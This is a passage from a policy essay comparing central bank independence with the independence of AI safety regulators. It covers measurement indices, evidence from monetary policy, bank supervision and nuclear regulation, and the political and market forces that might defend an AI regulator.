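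The timing of departures is more revealing than their number. In 1995, Cukierman and Webb counted how often a central bank governor left within six months of a political transition. If governors last five years on average and leave at random times, the chance that one leaves in any given six months is about 10%. If a country replaces its governor within six months after six of its ten changes of government, politics is a much better explanation than chance.

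Replacing a central bank governor after an election may be routine, so someone has to judge the motive in each case. According to SUERF's *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, case studies show that governments in many countries removed governors early and gained more influence over monetary policy as a result.

Counting departures also misses pressure that doesn't force anyone out, such as the attempt to remove Lisa Cook. The economist Carola Binder therefore went through analysts' country reports for mentions of political pressure on 118 central banks. In an average year, about 10% of them faced some. Thomas Drechsel has counted American presidents' recorded contacts with Fed officials. These measures capture pressure that laws and turnover rates don't, but they depend on someone noticing and recording it. They can also make an obedient bank look independent, because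 a government doesn't need to pressure a bank that already does what the government wants.

Researchers who each rely on a different single measure of independence can reach opposite conclusions about the same government. In *Populism and central bank independence*, Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan link populism to weaker legal protection but not to dismissals of governors, so a study of turnover alone would not have found the effect. Legal indices don't measure political pressure in practice. Eijffinger and de Haan's review of recent research found substantial evidence that legal independence doesn't shield central banks from this pressure, which often leads them to change their policies.

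The American AI center lost two directors within four months, which is fast even by the standards of Argentina's central bank. Its turnover is therefore informative despite the short period.

### From central banks to regulators

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi adapted the 1992 index to regulators in *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002). His index has 21 questions in five groups, which he called dimensions:

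- the status of the agency's head
- the status of its management board
- its relationship with government and parliament
- its financial and organisational autonomy
- its regulatory powers

He averaged the scores within each dimension and then averaged the five dimensions. In a later comparison of 17 European countries, he found that regulators of electricity and telecommunications had more formal independence than those for food, medicines and the environment. This fits the theory that governments delegate most when they need to reassure investors. The finding is less encouraging for AI safety regulation, which has more in common with regulating medicines than telecommunications.

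Gilardi's index has the same weakness as the index it was modelled on. Nobody knows whether its five dimensions deserve equal weight. Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop tried to estimate the weights from data in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* (2012). They treated independence as a hidden trait that makes certain legal features more likely, much as ability makes a pupil more likely to answer exam questions correctly. A feature that turns up at random gets little weight, but if agencies with for-cause protection usually have the other protections too, that feature gets more weight because it is a good indicator of the trait.

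Estimating the weights from the data produces a margin of error for each agency, which a simple average doesn't. But the weights reflect only which features tend to occur together. If hardly any legislatures gave their agencies secure funding, and secure funding didn't tend to accompany other features, it would get little weight, even if an agency without it could never defy a minister.

In *De Facto Independence after Delegation* (2007), Martino Maggetti compared statutes with practice at 16 Western European agencies, looking at their independence from both politicians and the firms they regulated. He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age and its membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. Hanretty and Koop later found that regulators with stronger legal protection do tend to be more independent of politicians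 in practice. The two findings are compatible because legal protection can make independence more likely without guaranteeing it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes indicators for regulators in sectors such as energy, telecommunications and transport. They score independence, accountability and scope of action from 0 (best) to 6 (worst). The independence questions cover influence from industry as well as from government, which is an advantage over Gilardi's index. But the answers come from national authorities. Adrian and colleagues found that several central banks said price stability was their main objective when their laws suggested otherwise, so official answers need checking.

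### An illustration: scoring three AI regulators

This example compares an office inside a ministry, a commission whose members can be removed only for cause, and an industry-funded body under light federal supervision. The scores are invented, but they follow Gilardi's method.

The head of the commission scores 0.7, the average of six scores. A seven-year term scores 0.8, appointment by the president and Senate together scores 0.75, and dismissal only for cause scores 0.67. The ban on holding another government job and the legal requirement to be independent each score 1. Unlimited reappointment by the president scores 0 because it gives the head a reason to please the president. The table gives the results for all five dimensions.

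| Dimension | Office inside a ministry | Protected commission | Industry-funded body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency head | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Management board | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Relations with government and legislature | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Money and organisation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Regulatory powers | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Average with equal weights** | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| **Average if money and organisation count for half** | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
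| **Average without regulatory powers** | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

The commission scores highest with equal weights, but the industry-funded body scores higher once the money and organisation dimension counts for more than about 43% of the total. There is a precedent for giving one dimension that much weight, since limits on lending make up half of the 1992 index. The industry-funded body also scores slightly higher than the commission if regulatory powers are left out of the index. There is a good case for leaving them out, because they determine what a body can do and not whose orders it takes. The office comes last whatever the weights, since it has the lowest score on every dimension.

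*Slaughter* removed for-cause protection from agencies like this commission, but this lowers the commission's average score only from 0.74 to about 0.70, because dismissal is one of six questions about the head and one of six about the board. An all-or-nothing rule like the one Adrian and colleagues use seems to give a much more accurate result. Under it, the head and the board would each score 1 before the ruling and 0 after it, and the average would fall from 0.86 to 0.46.

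A bigger problem is that Gilardi's index gives full marks for funding from outside the government, so an agency funded by fees from the firms it regulates scores higher on funding than one funded by taxes. The Office of Thrift Supervision would have received full marks for funding even though it depended on fees from Washington Mutual.

Suppose the industry-funded body scored 0.2 on a separate index of distance from industry, because developers pay for it, lend it staff and help choose its board, and the ministry office scored 0.7. Averaging the two indices with equal weights would put the industry-funded body at 0.41 and the office at 0.38. They would look like similar, mediocre regulators, even though the office would struggle to resist a minister and the industry-funded body would struggle to resist a developer. It is better to publish the two scores separately.

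### What an index for AI regulators would need

No index of the independence of AI regulators seems to be in common use. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades developers, not the bodies that oversee them. Existing indices for regulators would cover appointments and budgets well enough, but they were designed for bodies that already know roughly what they are regulating, such as an electricity regulator that can look up a tariff. An AI regulator may learn almost nothing about an unreleased model unless its developer cooperates.

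| Feature to add | Score near 0 | Score near 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer decides, one release at a time | The regulator has a legal right to test before release, with penalties that hurt |
| Control over publication | A minister or developer can hold back a report | The regulator must publish by a fixed date and can withhold only security details |
| Choice of assessor | The developer hires and can replace its assessor | The regulator assigns the assessor |
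| Largest payer | One developer provides a large share of the budget | No developer's payments matter much |
| Review of rules | The president's staff can delay or block a rule | The regulator can issue rules without permission |

The EU AI Office would score fairly high on access, because the Commission can demand to evaluate a model, while the American and British bodies would score near 0. Those two would also score near 0 on publication, since neither has a legal right to publish over its government's objections. But only the British body still publishes test results on particular models, and an index based only on law would miss that difference.

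Access and publication also depend on each other. A regulator that scores 0.9 on access and 0.1 on publication would average 0.5, but the public would learn very little from its tests. Multiplying the scores gives 0.09, which better describes how much outsiders can check.

Choosing weights for an index of AI regulators' independence would be harder than it was for indices of central bank independence. Economists could compare those indices with inflation in dozens of countries. Only a handful of public bodies test frontier models, and serious AI accidents are too rare to show which of those bodies is doing well. For now, separate scores for each component would be less misleading than a single number.

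Some measures of independence in practice would be easy to collect, even for a single regulator. Researchers could record how many frontier models it tested before release, how long it took to publish the results, and how many of its staff left to join a developer it had assessed. If it tested nine of ten new models one year and three of ten the next, with no change in the law, people would have good reason to ask whether someone had stopped it from testing more.

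## What independence has achieved in central banks and safety regulators

Most of the evidence on what independence achieves comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries and found that inflation tended to be lower and more stable where the central bank was independent of politicians. Independence seemed to lower inflation while making little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates.

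Textbooks still plot countries' average inflation against the independence of their central banks, as in Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. From 1955 to 1988, inflation averaged about 3% a year in West Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent.

### Objections to comparing countries

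Sixteen countries are too few to rule out other explanations for low inflation, such as Posen's theory that bankers protect central banks and also oppose inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* reports the objection that such studies found only the immediate cause of low inflation, not the ultimate one.

It also warns that some of the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates. Until the early 1970s, most rich countries tied their currencies to the dollar, so their central banks had limited freedom to choose an inflation rate, even if they were legally independent.

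Inflation can also affect independence. A government with stable prices has little reason to interfere with its central bank, which makes independence look more effective than it is. But a country that has suffered high inflation may make its central bank independent as a remedy, which makes independence look less effective. Baumann and colleagues cite evidence that between 1990 and 2003 the largest changes in independence came in countries that started with high inflation and little independence.

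They tried to find out whether independence itself lowers inflation by estimating what inflation would have been in 2010 if every country had had an independent central bank from 1998 to 2008, and if none had. They had enough data for 60 countries. In a simple comparison, inflation had fallen by 2.3 percentage points since 2000 in countries with independent central banks and by 1.0 in countries without them. They then mapped how politics, law and the economy affect one another to decide which differences between countries to adjust for, and chose past inflation, political institutions, political instability and how open the central bank was about its decisions.

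After these adjustments, independence raised inflation by an estimated 0.01 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.48 points to a rise of 1.50. Typical inflation in those years was about 4%, so a fall of 1.48 points would have been large, and the study can't rule it out. When the researchers adjusted for every variable they had measured, the estimate was a fall of 0.44 points, with an even wider interval.

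The study also classed central banks as either independent or dependent, with a cutoff of 0.45 on a legal index from 0 to 1, so a bank that scored 0.46 counted as independent and one that scored 0.44 did not. Wars and missing data kept many unstable countries out of the sample, although an independent central bank might matter most where the government is desperate for money.

Other research is more favourable. Most recent studies of changes in central bank law link greater independence to lower inflation, according to Eijffinger and de Haan's 2026 survey. Research on the European Central Bank's blog, covering 155 central banks over 50 years, found that independent banks controlled inflation better, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026). The European Central Bank has an obvious interest in that finding, but the finding is consistent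 with most of the literature. The size of the effect and how much of it comes from the law itself are much less certain.

### When politicians replace the governor

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied changes of governor instead of changes in the law. They read news reports on 132 changes in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024 and judged 50 of them to be politically motivated. In some of these, the government forced out a governor whose policies it disliked, and in others it picked an ally. All but five of the 50 were in emerging markets. A country's score on an index of legal independence was almost unrelated to how often politically motivated changes happened.

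Short-term interest rates fell and inflation rose after the announcement of a politically motivated change, compared with countries that had no such change at the time. Economic growth also rose for a while, so the politicians gained some benefit.

The damage to credibility depended on whether the new governor was unorthodox, which Bolhuis and colleagues defined as favouring unconventional policies, such as helping to finance the government. When a politically motivated change brought in an unorthodox governor, forecasters raised their long-term inflation expectations by about one percentage point more than in comparable countries over two years. Long-term expectations didn't change when the new governor was orthodox. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data include only 18 politically motivated appointments of unorthodox governors. Still, the result suggests that people judge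 a regulator partly by the record of the person in charge, even if they dislike how that person got the job.

### Nixon's pressure on the Federal Reserve

*Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) measures pressure within a single country, using the White House's minute-by-minute logs of whom the president meets and phones. The logs from 1933 to 2016 record more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, 92% of them with the chair. Richard Nixon had 160 contacts in less than six years, while Bill Clinton had six in eight years.

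A president may call the Fed's chair during a recession for advice rather than to apply pressure, and the Fed may cut interest rates because of the same recession. Anyone who simply compared contacts with interest rates would mistake the effect of the recession for the effect of the call. Drechsel therefore chose the second half of 1971, when the contacts were clearly political.

Nixon believed that tight money had contributed to his defeat in the 1960 election, and he wanted a strong economy for the November 1972 election. He had appointed his friend Arthur Burns chair of the Fed, and the two were in contact 34 times in those six months. Burns wrote in his diary that Nixon had sent him a stern letter urging him to expand the money supply and predicting disaster if he didn't. On a secret White House tape, Nixon asked an adviser whether he had pushed Burns as far as he could.

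Burns's colleagues seem to have thought policy was too loose. From his appointment until the election, 20 of the 22 dissenting votes on the Fed's interest rate committee favoured tighter policy. Between the election and Nixon's resignation, 12 of the 17 dissents favoured easier policy.

Drechsel put the number of contacts into a statistical model along with interest rates, prices, output and government finances. The model predicts each quarter's figures from earlier ones and attributes whatever it can't predict to a set of unexpected shocks. Many different sets of shocks would fit the data equally well, so he kept only those in which one shock, which he called political pressure, met three conditions:

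- it raised the number of contacts between the president and the Fed
- it lowered interest rates and raised prices, both at once and in the following quarter
- it explained more of the jump in contacts in late 1971 than all the other shocks together

Drechsel estimates that a shock that adds ten contacts between the president and Fed officials in a quarter lowers interest rates by about one percentage point and leaves prices about 4% higher after several years. By the same estimate, six months of pressure at half of Nixon's level (17 contacts rather than 34) raises prices by about 7% over the next decade. An earlier version of the paper, *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), put the increase at more than 8%.

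A 7% increase spread over ten years adds about 0.7 percentage points to inflation each year. That matters, but American prices doubled between 1971 and 1981, so most of that decade's inflation had other causes.

Drechsel found no sign that the pressure raised output, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gain or a loss. Handlan (2024), in *Discussion*, offers an explanation based on Barro and Gordon's theory, in which only surprise inflation raises output. Newspapers reported on presidents' pressure on the Fed, so people could expect the inflation. Drechsel's data fit this explanation, because inflation expectations rose much more after political pressure than after an ordinary cut in interest rates. But Bolhuis and colleagues did find faster growth after political interference, so the evidence that pressure raises prices is stronger than the evidence that politicians gain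 nothing from it.

### How much one episode can prove

Drechsel assumed part of his result by requiring prices to rise at first, so the data could determine only how much they rose and for how long. When he dropped the condition about 1971, the effect on prices became too uncertain to distinguish from zero within a year. The main estimate therefore depends heavily on that condition, which concerns how one president treated one Fed chair for six months.

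Nixon also ended the dollar's link to gold and froze wages and prices in August 1971, and an oil embargo followed in 1973. Handlan suggested adding a condition to the model so that inflation caused by the embargo is not counted as an effect of Nixon's earlier pressure. There is also disagreement about Burns. The economic historian Robert Hetzel argued that Burns blamed inflation on forces such as union power. If so, Burns might have kept policy loose even without pressure.

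Drechsel checked his result by estimating the effect of a general inflation shock in late 1971 without the data on contacts, and prices rose only briefly. He also added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s and got similar results. These checks make a coincidence less likely, but two episodes are still very few. Even in the main estimate, the 68% range for the effect on prices lies entirely above zero only at some points in time, and a 68% range is a much looser standard than the 95% intervals in the study by Baumann and colleagues.

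Counting contacts also misses public pressure. President Trump had only nine contacts with the Fed's chair in his first term, according to the chair's calendars, but he often attacked the Fed on social media.

The law already protected Burns's seat on the Fed's board in 1971, so he had the legal means to resist presidential pressure, but he apparently didn't use them. The study therefore supports the theory that a central bank does better when it resists pressure, but it is weaker evidence that legal protection helps.

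### Bank supervisors and bad loans

Bank supervision resembles AI safety regulation more closely than setting interest rates does, because supervisors also try to prevent rare disasters at firms that would often rather take the risk. In *Regulatory and Supervisory Independence and Financial Stability*, Quintyn and Taylor (2002) argued that supervisors need independence for the same reasons central banks do, and that poor supervisory arrangements had made several banking crises much worse.

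*Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) found that banks had fewer loans that borrowers had stopped repaying after reforms that gave bank supervisors more independence. The study covered more than 3,000 banks in 43 countries from 1999 to 2019, and it measured independence by how well each country's law protected the supervisor's head, rules and budget from politicians.

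The researchers measured bad loans instead of counting banking crises because a count leaves out the crises that supervisors prevented. Looking at individual banks also reduced the problem of reverse causation, since trouble at one bank would rarely lead a country to change its law, while a wave of bank failures might.

They later extended the index to 98 countries. Sowerbutts (2025), in *Regulatory independence and financial stability*, reports that a one-unit increase on the index went with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in a bank's share of bad loans, for example from 5% to 4.6%. The independence of the central bank's monetary policy did not predict bad loans, so a country can't assume that an independent central bank will also give it independent supervision.

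According to the World Bank's account of the later study, the result held for large and small banks, state-owned and private banks, and banks with and without political connections. It also held when the researchers used instrumental variables, a method for isolating changes in independence that are unrelated to the banks' condition. However, the index covers only formal independence, and the effect was less certain during crises. Sowerbutts says the data couldn't show whether independence leads to fewer systemic crises.

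More independence sometimes made things worse in countries where supervisors were already very powerful. The researchers suspect that banks had captured the supervisors, since their index measures independence from politicians but not from banks. If they are right, a powerful AI regulator free from political control would need protection from developers' influence even more than a weak one.

In the 2020 study, banks also lent less after supervisors became more independent, though they were no less profitable. They may have stopped making reckless loans or turned away good businesses, and total lending doesn't show which. The study suggests that independent supervisors were stricter and shows that bad loans fell, but it doesn't show that the country as a whole was better off.

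### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan's nuclear regulator before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between promoting the industry and regulating it. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the plant's backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

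A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear disaster was man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. Japan's nuclear safety agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power, but it hadn't made TEPCO prepare for one. In the early 1990s, when another Japanese safety body considered whether plants should prepare for long power cuts, it asked the power companies to write the justification for not doing so.

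TEPCO also withheld information. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, nearly three times the height the plant's defences allowed for. The company gave the agency that figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The Fukushima accident is good evidence that a body that promotes an industry makes a poor regulator of it, but it doesn't prove that an independent regulator would have saved the plant. The same agency oversaw the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres. Onagawa shut down safely, largely because its owner had built it on higher ground. The parliamentary commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise, so an independent body with the same staff might have believed TEPCO too.

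In September 2012, Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners need parliament's approval. Every reactor had to meet new standards before it could restart. The authority first rejected a reactor under these standards in November 2024, because the owner of the reactor, Tsuruga 2, couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it. Approval would have been tempting, since the reactor had been finished decades earlier and Japan imports most of its energy. By rejecting it anyway, the authority gave other owners a reason to take its standards seriously.

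Japan's caution also did harm. The economists Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that electricity became more expensive after the reactors closed, that people heated their homes less, and that the cold killed more people than the accident had. The new authority wasn't responsible for all of this, because nearly every reactor had stopped before it existed.

### The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission

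The United States separated the regulation of nuclear safety from the promotion of nuclear power in the 1970s, but its Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also let an owner's costs sway a safety decision. In late 2001, its staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year to check for cracks, then let the owner wait until February. Workers later found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, but the commission's chairman rejected that conclusion.

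Critics more often accuse the commission of being too strict. In a May 2025 order, President Trump complained that only two of the reactors it had authorised since 1978 had begun commercial operation. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for review. The commission then took nearly six years to certify it.

Independence may be partly to blame. The public will blame the commission if a reactor melts down, but when coal is burned because a reactor was never built, nobody can identify the people made ill by the smoke. Neither voters nor the president could easily remove the commissioners, so they had little reason to correct for this imbalance. They may have acted like the regulator in the licensing example that gave harm too much weight and blocked even the safe model.

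But licensing explains only part of the shortage of reactors. Between 2012 and 2018, the commission licensed 14 new ones, but companies have finished only two, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Cheap natural gas and high building costs ended most of the other projects. At Vogtle, the licence took about four years, and the reactors entered service more than a decade later. Strict rules probably added to building costs, so licensing times may understate the commission's effect.

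Elected politicians can correct an overcautious regulator without taking over its decisions. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to work more efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. The commission kept its power to decide individual cases.

Trump's order went much further, giving the commission at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor. It also required the commission to reconsider its radiation limits and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. In June 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the commission under President Biden, without giving a cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders row in the same direction. After *Slaughter*, the remaining commissioners can't expect the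 courts to protect them from being fired.

In December 2025, the commission's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, well ahead of the original schedule. The staff may have cut needless delay, or they may have avoided questions that would have annoyed the White House. Before the dismissal, outsiders would have had less reason to suspect that the staff had avoided questions. That suspicion makes the commission's approval less useful to TerraPower, even if the staff got every technical judgement right.

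### Whether independence prevents accidents

Researchers have linked independence to lower inflation and fewer bad loans, but they haven't shown that it prevents disasters. The nuclear cases suggest how a dependent regulator can fail, but serious accidents are too rare to test this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. If each of the country's roughly 94 reactors had exactly that chance, there would be one such accident about every 106 years on average.

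A country can make flying very safe even if its aviation regulator has little formal independence. The Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Transportation Department and relied too heavily on Boeing's employees when it certified the 737 MAX. Yet between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Airlines have their own strong reasons to be safe, since a crash is expensive and frightens customers away. Regulators can also learn from thousands of minor incidents a year.

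In the 1970s, Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, out of the Transportation Department so that it could criticise the department freely. The board can't fine an airline or ground a plane. It publishes the causes of each accident and recommends changes. Regulators and companies adopt most of these recommendations without being forced to, which suggests that they trust the board's findings. Nobody can say how much of aviation's safety record is due to the board's independence.

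## Does the central bank model carry over to AI safety?

American monetary policy meets most of the conditions for credible independence, and AI safety meets few of them.

| Condition | Monetary policy | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| A reason to delegate | Yes: governments want low inflation but are tempted to create surprises | Partly: only if leaders want the safety rule and would later be tempted to waive it |
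| Office-holders whom nobody can dismiss over policy | Mostly: the Fed kept its protection, though Trump is testing it | Not for an American regulator with enforcement powers; possible in Europe |
| Secure money | Yes: the Fed pays its own costs | No: budgets depend on politicians, or fees on a few developers |
| Expertise and information | Yes: the Fed can hire the economists it needs and collects its own data | Weak: developers pay far more and, outside the EU, control access |
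| A mandate outsiders can check | Yes: anyone can compare inflation with the target | Partly: tests and written reasons help, but no single number exists |
| Agreement on who gains and loses | Mostly, with disputes over side effects | Only on preventing a few extreme dangers |

A legislature could reduce some of these differences by giving the regulator a larger budget and a legal right to test models. Others would be harder to remove by law because they depend on investors, foreign governments and the technology itself.

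### What it costs to threaten a central bank

Investors can make interference with a central bank expensive without anyone organising them. Suppose they expect a newly obedient Fed to cut short-term interest rates by a percentage point and let inflation run a point higher for ten years. People who lend to the government for a few months will accept less interest, since short-term rates follow the Fed's, but those who lend for ten years will want about a point more because the dollars they get back will buy less. On $1 trillion of new ten-year borrowing, the government would pay an extra $10 billion a year. Mortgage rates tend to follow ten-year yields, so home buyers would pay more too.

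President Trump wanted Jerome Powell, who chaired the Fed until May 2026, to cut interest rates faster, and his attacks on the Fed gave investors several chances to react. The figures in the table come from CBS News for April, The Edge Singapore for July, *How much do investors really care about Fed independence?* for August, and Towfighi (2026), *Stocks waver, dollar slides after Trump ups the ante against Jerome Powell*, for January.

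| Date | Event | Government bonds | Dollar | S&P 500 share index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2025 | Trump calls Powell a "major loser" | – | Lowest since 2022 | Down 2.4% |
| 16 July 2025 | Reports that Trump may fire Powell | Two-year yield down as much as 0.08 points | Down as much as 0.7% | Down as much as 0.7% |
| 26 August 2025 | Day after Trump announces he is firing Lisa Cook | 30-year yield up 0.03 points | Down about 0.25% | Up 0.41% |
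| 12 January 2026 | News of a criminal investigation of Powell | Ten-year yield up to just under 4.2% | Down 0.3% | Flat |

The April fall was the largest, but investors were also worried about tariffs. The July losses were brief. Fortune (2025) reports that shares recovered some ground once Trump called it "highly unlikely" that he would fire Powell.

Some investors don't think independence matters much. Krishna Kumar, who manages a hedge fund's investments, called the concept "for the birds" and expects indebted governments to need more coordination with their central banks. But small price changes could also mean that investors expected the courts and Congress to stop Trump. According to Econbrowser's *Bond Yields and Dollar and Odds on Powell* (2026), a betting site's odds of Powell's early removal rose from 8% to 16.5% in January. They fell back to about 8% after a few Republican senators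 objected, the bond market reacted badly, and the White House softened its position slightly.

If the 8.5-point rise in the odds of Powell's removal caused the dollar's entire 0.3% fall, certain removal would have lowered the dollar by about 3.5%. This estimate is very rough. Powell also had only four months left as chair, and removing someone with years left to serve might have lowered the dollar more.

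The threat of a market fall can also fail because investors expect it to work. If they think a president will back down as soon as bond prices drop, they have little reason to sell, and without a sell-off the president sees no reason to back down.

Daily price changes may also miss a slower loss of confidence. In October 2026, Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook, as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. Her lawyer said she had "no legal obligation" to attend its hearing, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*. The German article *Lisa Cook*, which dates the hearing to 14 December, found no measurable market reaction to her refusal. But it put the ten-year yield at about 5.1%, almost a percentage point higher than in January. Worries about the Fed may explain part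 of that rise, but they are hard to separate from everything else that moves bond prices.

Politicians may even get some of what they want from public pressure. In *Jawboning the Fed*, Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026) used language models to sort Reuters reports from 1988 to 2025. They found that American officials publicly pressed the Fed for easier policy 579 times and for tighter policy 87 times. Each call for easier policy lowered the rate investors expected that month by about 0.009 percentage points, as if the chance of a quarter-point cut had risen by nearly four percentage points. The effect was larger when the Fed's board was aligned with the administration, which suggests that investors expected the pressure to work.

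The dollar weakened after these calls, but the inflation rates implied by bond prices didn't change. Baretti and colleagues conclude that investors expected lower rates without losing faith in the Fed's inflation target. They describe preliminary research by Frankovic and Karau, which found that Trump's interventions in his second term also lowered share prices and raised the price of gold. Investors may react strongly only when a threat looks serious.

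The Fed also had defenders in politics. In *Fed Board Members*, the journalist Josh Barro reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, refused to support Trump's choice to succeed Powell until the Justice Department closed its investigation. The Supreme Court also seems to have tried not to alarm investors. It posted *Slaughter* and *Cook* online at the same moment, and the Washington Examiner's *Roberts threads the needle on executive power* (2026) argues that it did so because markets would otherwise have spent half an hour not knowing whether the Fed was an exception.

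### Who would defend an AI regulator

If a president overruled an AI regulator to let a dangerous model onto the market, the developer's shares would probably rise. Investors who own shares in every industry would have more to fear, but the effect on overall share prices would be hard to see. If the decision added one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cut all share prices by 10%, prices should fall by 0.1%, which is less than they move on many ordinary days.

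Insurance premiums could give a clearer signal. In the licensing example, the expected harm was 1 with safeguards and 8 without them, so a developer that had to insure against all of it would pay about 7 more if it skipped the safeguards. But the developer would pay the higher premium, whereas the government itself pays when bond yields rise. The signal would also depend on laws that make developers liable and require them to buy insurance, and a president who wanted to help developers could press Congress to relax those laws as well.

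Customers tend to react late. Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, points out that travel sites let people avoid Boeing planes after the two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes prompted this, not the weak oversight that preceded them. Business customers might act sooner, since a hospital that can't test a model itself has good reason to care whether the approval was honest. But Mukunda also cites a Pew survey in which about 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, so a president has little public trust to lose on this issue.

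Allied governments could do more damage by refusing to accept American approvals. In March 2019, China and the EU grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Thomas describes a Google proposal under which each country would test its own companies' models and recognise the others' approvals. If an ally withdrew recognition after a president overruled the regulator, American developers would lose sales and complain to the White House. But the ally would also lose access to useful models, so it would be tempted not to carry out such a threat.

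Developers may be the regulator's most influential defenders. According to Claims Journal (2026), the Treasury's plan for an independent regulator came after Silicon Valley leaders complained about ad hoc restrictions. Mukunda argues that the industry can plan around rules it dislikes, but not around rules that change every four years or depend on favours. Thomas adds that developers want their rivals scrutinised. Developers would therefore have good reason to oppose a president who unfairly punished one of them or gave one a special waiver. But few would object if the president relaxed the rules for all of them at once. Bondholders, by contrast, lose from unexpected inflation even when others benefit.

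People who work on safety would be more likely to object to a general waiver. When Trump tried to fire Cook, the former Fed chair Janet Yellen publicly called the attempt "profoundly dangerous", and her experience gave the warning weight. AI has few comparable figures, but it could develop a profession of its own. Thomas would license safety officers inside the companies and give them a joint committee with direct access to the regulator's board. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, would protect developers' safety teams from dismissal and give them dedicated funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. He still thinks outside regulation is necessary.

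Government experts may become less able to speak up. A policy completed in February 2026 lets the administration remove dismissal protections from about 50,000 career civil servants. The policy faces a court challenge, but if it survives, Mukunda warns, a government employee could be fired for reporting that a favoured company's model is unsafe.

### One interest rate or decisions about named firms

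When the Fed changes its main interest rate, it can't exempt a company that supported the president. An AI regulator would decide whether a particular company could sell a particular model, so each decision would give someone a strong reason to seek a favour. Even a general rule can amount to a decision about one company if only one has built a model capable enough for the rule to apply.

Narrow decisions also have an advantage. An AI regulator can block one dangerous model without restricting others, whereas a central bank that raises interest rates to cool an overheated housing market also hurts manufacturers that played no part in the overheating.

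The same precision makes the regulator easier to misuse. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for AI based on bank regulation, warns that a powerful regulator could force developers to build secret access into their models, make them cooperate with intelligence services, or retaliate against companies that are out of political favour. It treats this as a serious limitation of its own proposal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that a central regulator would give every interest group a single body to lobby. For example, licensed professionals could ask it to require that one of them review any AI output that competes with their work.

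The Fed ran into some of these problems when it moved beyond setting interest rates. In *Reform the Federal Reserve's Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*, Katz and Miran (2024) object that its purchases of mortgage securities helped housing more than other sectors, and that its emergency lending involved choosing which borrowers deserved help. They think officials whom the president supervises directly should make such choices and regulate banks.

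Heynen, in *The Fed Under Fire*, agrees that wider powers gave the Fed more discretion and provoked a political backlash, but wants Congress to write the Fed's independence more clearly into law. Under Heynen's proposal, Congress would narrow the Fed's discretion only in controversial areas outside its core work, which Heynen says includes bank regulation. Both proposals deal with conflicts the Fed came to face gradually, after it had built a reputation for controlling inflation. An AI regulator would face similar conflicts from its first licensing decision.

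An AI regulator with one general instrument would avoid decisions about individual companies. *Lord, give me chastity and continence, but not yet* proposes a "global central bank for AI" that would aim for AI to automate perhaps 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of the world economy each year. At the midpoint, automating 10% of the economy would take 20 years. But nobody measures automation as reliably as statisticians measure prices, and a limit on total automation wouldn't stop a single model from helping someone build a weapon. Choosing the limit would also mean deciding how fast people should lose or change jobs, and therefore who gains and who loses.

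### National security and foreign competition

Governments seldom have a security reason to set a particular interest rate. The Fed did hold rates down during and just after the Second World War to help finance it, and regained its independence through a 1951 agreement with the Treasury. With AI, a security reason to intervene could arise even in peacetime, whenever a developer finishes a new model.

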